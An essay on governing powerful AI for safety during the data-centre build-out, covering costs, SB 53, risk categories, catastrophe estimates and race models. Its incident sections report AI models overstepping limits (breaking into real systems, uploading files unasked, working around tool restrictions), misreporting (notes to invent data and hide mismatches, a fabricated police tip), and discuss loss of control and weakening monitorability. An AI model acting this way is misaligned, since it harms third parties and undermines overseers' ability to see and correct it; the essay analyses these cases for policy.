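# Governing powerful AI for safety while the economy builds it out

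## What is being built, what is promised, and what safety governance means

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance is the set of laws, standards, institutions and company practices that steer how people develop and use AI. Since about 2024 it has had to keep up with a construction boom. Technology companies, encouraged by many governments, are building data centres and buying chips and electricity for them on a scale that economists compare with the building of the railways. Some of the people leading this effort promise that the resulting AI will make the world much richer and healthier, and some of them also say that it might kill millions of people, or worse. Legislators therefore have to decide whether and how to regulate AI progress for safety while the construction goes on.

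### The build-out

The build-out is the construction of data centres, the supply of specialised chips and power for them, and the policies that speed these up. The data centres, chips and power together make up compute, which developers use to train AI models and then run them for users. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the cost of a typical 200-megawatt training campus at about $8.2 billion, with roughly two thirds going to computing equipment and the rest to real estate and power infrastructure.

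Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026 by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. Consumption at data centres focused on AI grew by 50%. The IEA then expected data centres of all kinds to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of world electricity demand. By November it had raised that figure to about 1,000 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). The newer figure comes from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, 2026, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*), which is based on policies governments have adopted or announced, so it doesn't show what would happen if they changed course.

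Spending has grown faster than electricity. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet at about $97 billion in 2020, more than $400 billion in 2025, and a projected $800 billion or more in 2026. The 2026 total would be the first to exceed the five companies' operating cash flow, which is why they increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private lenders. The IEA concludes that the pace of construction now depends on sentiment in the capital markets and on whether investors keep believing that AI will be profitable.

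How much of the plan will be built is uncertain. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports the IEA's November figures as $4 trillion of spending by 2030, with 93 large "AI factories" totalling around 50 gigawatts. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032 for the United States alone, with 183 gigawatts of capacity complete by the end of that period. By comparison, a thousand terawatt-hours a year for all the world's data centres is an average draw of about 114 gigawatts. Data centres seldom run at full capacity, and Van Nieuwerburgh looks two years further ahead, but these differences hardly close the gap. The IEA expects that some projects will never be completed, and it points to shortages of grid connections, memory chips and gas turbines.

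The AI build-out has so far added rather little to the size of the American economy. The economist Jason Furman ran the Federal Reserve's main macroeconomic model with and without the boom, and estimated that the build-out has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the accompanying stock-market boom included. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, explains that spending on data centres and their equipment had risen 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend by the third quarter of 2026, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to domestic output. The remainder is close to his 0.3% estimate. Furman warns in *What If?* that this model tends to show small responses and that other models would give different answers. The estimate covers only the demand created by construction and rising share prices. It leaves out any productivity gains from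 using AI, which are what investors are paying for.

### Powerful AI and frontier models

The investment makes most sense if AI becomes much more capable than it is now. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects what he calls "powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Here powerful AI means AI that matches or exceeds top human experts across most intellectual work and can act on its own for long periods. A chess program that beats every grandmaster fails the first condition because it can do nothing else, and a model that answers hard chemistry questions fails the second if it needs a chemist to set each next step. An AI that met both conditions could carry out a research project from start to finish, and the owner of a large data centre could run a great many copies of it at once.

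In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei thinks powerful AI is likely to arrive if "scaling laws" hold for another year or two, which would mean between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Scaling laws are regularities researchers have found between the computing power that goes into a model and how well the model performs. They have held for over a decade, but the best-established ones concern how accurately a model predicts text. Using them to predict competence at a job is an extrapolation, though it has been successful so far.

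The tasks that AI models can complete on their own are quickly getting longer. The evaluation group METR tracks this with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. These are largely software tasks with answers that a grader can check. Powerful AI would have to handle tasks this long across most other intellectual work, and succeed more than half the time.

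A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The term is relative, so there were frontier models in 2020, when no model came anywhere near powerful AI, and there will be frontier models after powerful AI arrives. Lawmakers need a more definite threshold, and they usually base it on training compute or the developer's size. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires developers to disclose their safety practices, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

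Compute is useful for setting thresholds because a developer can count it before training ends, whereas dangerous abilities are found only when somebody looks for them. But as training methods improve, a threshold that once covered only the most capable models will eventually miss some that can do the same things with less compute.

### The abundance claim

The abundance claim is that AI will make goods, services, knowledge and health far cheaper and more plentiful. Some versions are stronger than others. In Amodei's, AI that far outperforms people at most cognitive tasks would bring "extremely rapid and robust economic growth" by speeding up science, technology and the running of businesses, and AI that helps build better AI might speed up growth further. He expects the largest humanitarian benefit to come from medicine. He gives a date for the arrival of such AI, but not for the growth.

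Other executives have said when they expect the benefits. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said on *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help cure all disease, perhaps within a decade or so.

All three men sell AI, which is a reason to discount what they say about its benefits, but people with no models to sell make the same claim in stronger terms. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. This might create enough material wealth to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy. They see "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within about ten years. They also warn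 that the same progress would bring new weapons and new ways for a small group to seize power, and that people would have to make decisions about these in quick succession, including some that would be hard to reverse.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by four economists on the Federal Reserve's staff, examines AI's effects on the American economy, mostly with data up to June 2026. It finds that adoption is growing fast but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The effects on jobs and overall productivity appear small, and the recent rise in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI. Furman thinks a small productivity gain is beginning to appear, though it is hard to detect.

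The abundance claim is about AI that does not yet exist, so none of this refutes it. But the claim rests on forecasts, and nobody has yet observed the growth. It would be better tested if models reached the level Amodei describes and the economy failed to follow. He says this could happen in drug development, where a new drug typically spends seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline and a surge of good candidates might overwhelm it.

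"Abundance" is also the name of a largely unrelated political movement. In their book *Abundance* (2025), the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue that America has made it too hard to build things. *Two Cheers for Abundance* (2026), a sympathetic but critical reading from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a centre-right think tank, highlights two of their points. The first is that growth and innovation will do more for people than fighting over how to divide what already exists, and the second is that accumulated rules and procedures have given activists a series of vetoes. The paper cites a federal broadband programme as an example. Congress set aside $42.5 billion in 2021 to connect places without high-speed internet, and officials then attached conditions on union labour, wages, minority-owned contractors and climate, which raised costs and delayed construction.

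Klein and Thompson promise that homes, power lines and broadband will become plentiful once governments remove the obstacles to building them, which does not depend on any advance in AI. One can accept this promise and reject Amodei's forecast, or the reverse. The two overlap on data centres, which need permits and grid connections. The movement's members disagree about how far their case against procedure extends to rules about AI itself.

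### What counts as safety governance

Safety governance means rules and institutions meant to keep powerful AI from causing severe harm. Severe harm means mass casualties, enormous damage or, at the extreme, people permanently losing control of their own future. In public debate, people regularly confuse safety governance with three other things governments do about AI.

Governments can promote the AI industry through faster permits, cheap land, tax breaks or help in getting chips. A government can promote an industry and regulate its safety at the same time, and often does, but the two jobs conflict when one office does both. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed nuclear power until Congress split the commission in 1974 and gave licensing to a separate regulator.

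Siting and utility rules are another. They determine where a data centre may be built, how it connects to the grid and who pays for new power lines, which can matter a good deal to the neighbours. The IEA finds that data centres can raise electricity prices where supply is tight, but do not necessarily do so, and it recommends tariffs that share the cost of grid upgrades fairly. Amodei thinks AI companies should absorb the price increases. He also suspects that much of the hostility to data centres is unease about what AI will do to the economy. If he is right, a town could win every concession it wants on noise and electricity bills and still be uneasy about AI's economic effects.

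The third is ordinary consumer protection, which guards buyers and users of a product against defects, deception and unsuitable sales. AI products need it as much as toys and mortgages do.

To tell whether a rule is safety governance, we can usually ask whether it would still have a point if no AI model could ever cause harm on a mass scale. If it would, the rule probably serves another purpose.

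Whether a rule counts as safety governance depends on its purpose. A limit on the water a data centre may use for cooling does not count, because it would serve the same purpose if the building only stored photographs. It would also offer little protection against a dangerous model, which a developer could train where water is more plentiful. Strict enough limits in enough places would slow the build-out and perhaps AI progress too, but only as a side effect. If a legislature capped data-centre capacity in order to slow the growth of dangerous AI abilities, the cap would be safety governance, whether or not it was good policy.

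An age rule for chatbots is harder to classify, because the harm it aims to prevent can be as grave as a child's death. It belongs with consumer protection, because it would be useful even if all models were weak. A small, cheap chatbot can harm a lonely thirteen-year-old, and checking ages does not stop an adult from misusing a very capable one. The classification reflects which tools fit the problem, not how urgent it is. A legislature that passes such a rule helps children but does not reduce catastrophic risk.

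A required test for help with biological weapons fits the definition because it would be pointless if models could give no such help, and because it mostly protects strangers who never used the product. Amodei proposes a version in which a qualified third party would have to test models above a compute threshold in four areas: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control (AI systems acting against the intentions of the people responsible for them, who cannot readily stop them) and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. That power matters because a law that only required testing would inform the public but leave the release decision to the developer.

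## Which risks are serious enough to govern

Many people who worry about powerful AI would add concentration of power to the four dangers that Amodei wants models tested for. Examining a model can't reveal this danger, because it depends on who controls the model. The evidence for the five dangers is uneven. By December 2026 there was a good deal of evidence for cyberattack, but very little for concentration of power beyond an argument.

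### Telling the risks apart

Misuse means using an AI model to help cause harm on purpose. A criminal who gets a model to write ransomware is misusing it, and so is a terrorist who gets one to explain how to grow a pathogen.

Loss of control occurs when an AI acts against its overseers' intentions and is hard to stop. It can happen without anyone meaning harm. If a hospital's model recommends the wrong dose of a drug, it has acted against everyone's intentions, but this is an ordinary malfunction because the hospital can quickly switch it off. If the model had copied itself to servers the hospital did not know about, switching it off would do little because the copies could keep running. Some cases start as misuse and become loss of control, for instance when someone releases an agent (a model that takes actions by itself) with instructions to spread and then cannot recall it.

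AI that speeds up its own development could cause harm indirectly, by leaving less time to deal with other risks. Suppose it takes six months to build good safeguards against a new dangerous ability. If such abilities arrive once a year, the safeguards are in place half the time. If they arrive every four months, at least one ability always lacks safeguards, even if researchers approved every step.

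Concentration of power is a risk even when AI does exactly what its owners want, because a small group could use it to gain a hold over a state or an economy that nobody else can contest. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. An AI workforce might remove that check. An ordinary monopolist can overcharge customers but still depends on employees, courts and police who answer to others.

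### The legal definition in California

California has put figures on how bad the harm must be. Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the statutory text, which defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. An analysis for the California Assembly makes clear that the harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does something on a short list:

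- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* sets out the casualties and the listed conduct as if either were enough. The law requires both.

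The single-incident rule leaves out harm that accumulates. A thousand attacks that cost $5 million each would do $5 billion of damage, and none would qualify. The oversight condition is stranger, because it can treat two equally damaging attacks differently. If a gang directed a model step by step through an attack that cost hospitals $3 billion, the attack would fall outside the item on cyberattacks because people supervised the model throughout. If the gang had only picked the target and left the model to do the rest unsupervised, the attack would probably fall inside it.

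The list omits concentration of power, and the statute expressly excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. The list also omits faster AI research, except where it contributes to one of the listed harms. The definition has no higher tier for existential risk, so an explosion that injures 60 people falls in the same category as the end of humanity. A single category may be sensible in a disclosure law, which has to define when a duty begins, but it makes the definition a poor guide to how serious each risk is.

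### Cyberattack

Claude Mythos Preview gave an early sign of how much damage a frontier model could do to computer systems. In April 2026, Anthropic kept it from general release and let selected organisations use it for defence through Project Glasswing (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). Within a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser and in other important programs. Opus 4.6, the company's previous public model, had found about 500 in open-source software. The two counts come from different searches, so their ratio does not measure how much better the newer model was.

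After finding a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something forbidden, such as reading another program's memory. Taking over a machine often requires combining several exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that exploit development worried them more than bug-finding did, because Mythos Preview could do all these steps and assemble complete attacks. According to Anthropic, the model did so when a user told it to, so this is evidence about misuse, in particular the supervised kind that SB 53 handles awkwardly.

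The same ability helps defenders, who can search their own software for flaws before attackers do. But a flaw stays open until someone writes a fix, distributes it and persuades people to install it. When Anthropic announced its findings, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched.

Later models went further. On 1 December 2026, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking exercise, in which the institute had planted no flaw for them to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), urging every organisation to reconsider its risk.

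These are tests, and a similar change took some months to appear in real attacks. At the start of November, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that software companies were fixing flaws in record numbers but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to better ones, with software meant for authorised security testing. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that one such tool, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission, and that the FBI had warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using it.

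The NCSC said AI tools had made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but had given attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked. None of the weaknesses were new, and good basic security would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency also expects AI to make hostile groups more efficient without changing what they want. So the observed rise in crime came from the use of widely available models for familiar kinds of attack, while the most alarming results came from models that few people could use. Widely available models may eventually produce similar results, since open models have tended to catch up.

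AI has also begun to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview, neither of which affected any system in use. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improved on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

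In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and were withholding their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, were unaffected. Johnson (2026) took this as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse is imminent, which seems right. Still, both companies brought forward their own move to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, and their willingness to take on that expense suggests they consider the weaknesses serious. Since the two laboratories found weaknesses separately, a third might too, and the companies noted that American laboratories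 are not the only ones doing research.

### Biological weapons

The worst misuse of AI could be biological, because nobody can recall a contagious disease or stop it with a software patch. But the evidence that AI has made a biological attack more likely is much weaker than the evidence on hacking.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February, found that general-purpose models could supply expert-level laboratory instructions and details about pathogens. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it does not show that models have given novices such help.

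A model's user still has to do the laboratory work. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, the research group Active Site asked 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks resembling those needed to make a virus. Some had mid-2025 models and the internet, while others had only the internet. About 5% of the people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, against about 7% of those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The models tested are now old, and the results are weak evidence of how much AI would help a trained biologist with one hard step. They do suggest that a model's score on a written biology test overstates what a beginner can do in the laboratory with its help.

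### Agents that went beyond their instructions

The Safety Report judged in February that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a full loss of control but were improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. Over the rest of the year, companies reported a series of cases in which models did things that nobody responsible for them had wanted, which met the first half of the definition.

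In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic then searched its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published in September, describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the tests and connected them to the internet. A model that attacks a real company because it believes the company is simulated has made a serious mistake, but a more innocent one than if it had known the company was real.

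That excuse is weaker for Claude Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access, as the institute usually did at the time. The model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, it went outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

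How common such behaviour looks depends on what one counts. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found only its four known cases at that level of severity, but in most of those transcripts the model had little chance to break into anything. The rate of nine in 43, about a fifth, comes from a setting where the model had hacking skills, a goal and a way out. Neither figure is much of a guide to an ordinary customer's use of Claude.

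OpenAI's six reports of 16 September describe a different problem. *OpenAI flags new incidents of 'concerning' behavior* (Chan, 2026) describes an unreleased model that wrote instructions into its own notes to disregard its usual constraints. Another model told itself to invent missing data, and an agent left itself a reminder to hide information that did not match. In another case, an agent had worked out an answer with code but needed a source to cite, so it uploaded a file to the public internet without asking. All of this happened in training or evaluation. Concealment matters more than the immediate damage because people correct a model based on what they can see it doing. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

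OpenAI concluded that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Alignment here means getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend.

### The false tip to the police

The most ridiculed incident also did the least harm. On 18 July, Anthropic was using Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model reached a Philadelphia police page with a tip form for an unsolved murder, and wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene. It had seen nobody, and the page contained no description.

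Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, or sending personal details or anything destructive. They did not prohibit filling in forms. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators. The police learned of it 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

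The model was making up a plausible example, as it had been asked to, in a place where the example had consequences. Nothing suggests an intent to mislead detectives. The incident was not a loss of control in the full sense, because nobody tried to stop the model and failed. Filling in a web form also doesn't show that a model could do anything catastrophic.

The case does show that a model can follow the letter of a list of prohibitions and still do something that any sensible employee would know not to do. It also shows that a leading developer took months to notice and report this. Both failures would matter more if the model had better skills and wider access. The danger from an agent depends on how often it oversteps, what it can do when it does, and how soon somebody notices. The tip is evidence about overstepping and noticing, but evidence about ability has to come from Mythos.

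Even then we cannot simply add the two together. A stronger model might understand better than Haiku that sample text does not belong in a murder inquiry. But the British tests are a reason not to rely on this, since Mythos 5 was far more capable and its actions affected real organisations. Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to a pattern it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task as given. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) lists such workarounds, including reaching data behind a fee and using link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool. Anthropic considers them much less severe than the hacking incidents. Persistence is also part of what customers pay for in an agent, so it may be hard to train away without making the product worse.

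### Faster research and concentrated power

Evidence on AI that speeds up its own development is mostly indirect. The software tasks METR uses to measure AI's fast-growing time horizons resemble much of the daily work of AI research. The cryptographic discoveries show that models can help produce new results in a demanding field. But research also requires choosing which questions are worth asking and waiting for experiments that use scarce compute. If those steps stay slow, they will limit how much automating the rest speeds up the whole process. For example, if AI did 90% of a laboratory's work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old pace, the laboratory would become only ten times faster.

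Nobody has yet used AI to seize a country, but a few organisations have exclusive access to some abilities. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, and according to Axios, OpenAI was planning a similarly restricted release. By December, two companies and the US government knew of weaknesses in internet cryptography and were keeping the details from everyone else. These were reasonable precautions, and there is no sign that anybody has abused them. But they show that reducing one risk can increase another, because restricting access to a dangerous model makes misuse by criminals less likely and gives more power to the few who have it.

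### Where the probabilities come from

People often put a number on the chance that AI leads to catastrophe. In September 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Such estimates can't be based on past cases, as an insurer's estimate of house fires is, because there are none.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. Those asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment gave a median answer of 5%. Others were asked for the chance that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. The two groups were different people, but the gap suggests that many respondents had no settled figure in mind.

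Forecasting tournaments give people more time and more reason to be careful. In one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, specialists in AI risk gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. "Superforecasters", people with good records on short-term political and economic questions, gave 0.38%. Neither group changed its estimate much after months of argument. Neither is obviously more trustworthy, because skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to a question about 2100, and the specialists probably found AI risk alarming before they entered the field.

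A third method breaks the disaster into steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). His steps run from whether people will be able to build powerful agents by 2070, through whether aligning them will prove much harder than building attractive but misaligned ones, to whether misaligned agents would permanently disempower humanity and whether that would be an existential catastrophe. He multiplied his estimates for the six steps, each conditional on the ones before:

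0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The method shows where people disagree, but its result is very sensitive to the probabilities chosen. Setting the third, fourth and fifth to 0.60, 0.80 and 0.60 gives 14%, while setting them to 0.20, 0.50 and 0.20 gives 1%. None of these values is unreasonable. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to above 10%.

The published figures also differ in the outcome and period they cover. Some are for extinction and others for the broader outcome of things going very badly, and some run to 2070 and others to 2100. Correcting for this would narrow the range, but much of the disagreement would remain. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues had concerned experts and sceptics debate one clearly defined existential catastrophe for eight weeks, and the groups' final median estimates were 20% and 0.12%. Their views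 on the next thousand years were much closer, which suggests that a good part of their disagreement was about how fast things will change.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) gives the fullest alternative account of the risks. Electricity and the internet were also "normal" in their sense. Both transformed society, but over decades, while people and institutions adapted.

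Narayanan and Kapoor's account depends on separating what a model can do from the power that people give it. An invention has to become a product, and then organisations have to rearrange their work around it, which takes longest where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals and power stations do not hand over their controls because a model did well on a benchmark. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore consider the catastrophic version of misalignment speculative. It assumes that people would entrust something vital to a system that had not proved itself on lesser tasks, and they argue that a system liable to misread its goals that badly would already have failed visibly.

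Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the model is the wrong place for the main defence against misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a salesman from a fraudster. Mail filters and bank fraud checks have more information, and they work whichever model the criminal used. Defenders can use AI too. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry a good deal about inequality, concentrated power and other harms that earlier technologies caused, and they think restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies would make some of these worse.

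Much of what happened in 2026 fits this account. The NCSC found attackers exploiting old weaknesses that basic precautions would have closed. An ordinary spam label kept the false tip from detectives. After the hacking incidents, the British institute stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests, and Anthropic cut off live access for its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring worked. Engineers in any industry respond to accidents this way. No AI incident described here came close to 50 casualties or, as far as anyone has reported, $1 billion in damage.

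The incidents cast doubt on the idea that slow adoption will protect us. The models that broke into real systems did so while their developers or a government institute were testing them, before any hospital had to decide whether to trust them. Criminals also have no cautious procurement process to slow them down. Martin reports that David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. And however quickly a model finds a weakness in the internet's cryptography, replacing that cryptography takes years.

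Early failures are useful warnings only if someone notices them in time. One of Anthropic's four break-ins happened in January, but the company did not find it until August, after an earlier search had missed it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that this calls for better monitoring, which they favour, and does not show that superintelligent machines are about to escape. The incidents so far cannot settle that disagreement, because in each one people could stop the model once they knew what it was doing. If a developer knew what its model was doing and still could not stop it, the incident would be much harder to describe as normal.

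## The argument for governing AI progress, premise by premise

Evidence that AI can do severe harm does not settle what governments should do about it. A government could accept that the danger is real and still leave it to the developers, or to the courts after the event. Getting from the danger to safety governance takes four more claims, and most critics reject only one or two of them. The full argument has five premises:

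1. Powerful AI carries a serious chance of severe harm.
2. Developers would bear little of that harm, and competition pushes them to accept more risk than society would.
3. Nobody could undo some of the harm, or pay for it afterwards.
4. Public bodies can lower the risk at an acceptable cost.
5. Acting before the harm is plain is better than waiting.

The conclusion is that safety governance should grow with the build-out. More compute lets developers train stronger models and run more copies of them, so a testing office that could handle last year's models gradually falls behind. But oversight should follow what models can do, and construction is only a rough guide to that because training methods also improve.

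The premise about severe harm can hold even if extinction is unlikely or impossible. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, is sceptical of existential risk, partly because useful knowledge is so unevenly spread. In a comment on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he writes that a chip manufacturer using AI agents will want firm guarantees that its rivals cannot get at its data, so no single system will know everything. But he makes an exception for biology, and he worries about catastrophes short of extinction. Those worries are enough to support the premise, so his objection to AI regulation must concern a later step in the argument.

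### How a race erodes safety

A developer that causes a disaster can lose no more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion did $10 trillion of damage, it could not pay for the other $9 trillion, so it would have had little financial reason to guard against that part. Competition further weakens the incentive to take precautions, because they take time that a rival may use to get ahead.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a rival's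 success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If all choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team cut its safety by a small amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ.
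- With probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. This costs it ε/*n*.

Teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at

*s* = μ / (*en*)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. When μ = 1, dropping every precaution is worth as much in the race as the largest possible advantage in skill. Two teams with *e* = 1 then settle on *s* = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. With two teams and *e* = 0.5 it falls to zero.

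If the two hostile teams in the race each know their own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by taking risks.

The teams in this model choose how careful to be, whereas the three laboratories in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, choose how fast to go. They start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one laboratory would destroy all three businesses. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize, and each laboratory's odds of winning are better the earlier it finishes.

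Consider a laboratory deciding whether to take an extra month. It will do so only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly hazard rates added up over the whole period) by enough to make up for the delay. Three things raise that hurdle. Money later is worth less than money now, which Gan puts at 0.25% a month. The laboratory also counts only the danger to its own business, a third of the danger to all three, so it needs three times the safety gain. And the month might cost it the prize. Gan writes the hurdle as

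*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π = 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.083

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of everything at stake. Under a rule that bound all three laboratories, the hurdle would be 0.0025, about a thirtieth as high, because nobody loses the prize to a rival if everyone waits.

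The racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule extends this to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed, so these figures are not forecasts. When he starts from 25% instead, the common rule lowers the chance to about 4%. The rule also leaves capability research with 0.06% of compute, which is close to a halt. A rule that could delay AI by a year at most would lower the chance only from 75% to 47%. The benefit also depends on safety researchers using the time well. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure, and the common rule would not slow anyone down.

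Gan's result about acting alone is more useful for policy. If one laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut research only from 50% of their compute to 35%, and the industry gets about a quarter of the reduction in risk that the common rule would bring. This is a reason to doubt voluntary restraint. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, promising safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. Extra safety work helps in Gan's model, but the laboratories use part of the benefit to go faster. Raising safety research from 5% of compute to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, while the same increase under a common rule would lower it to 4%.

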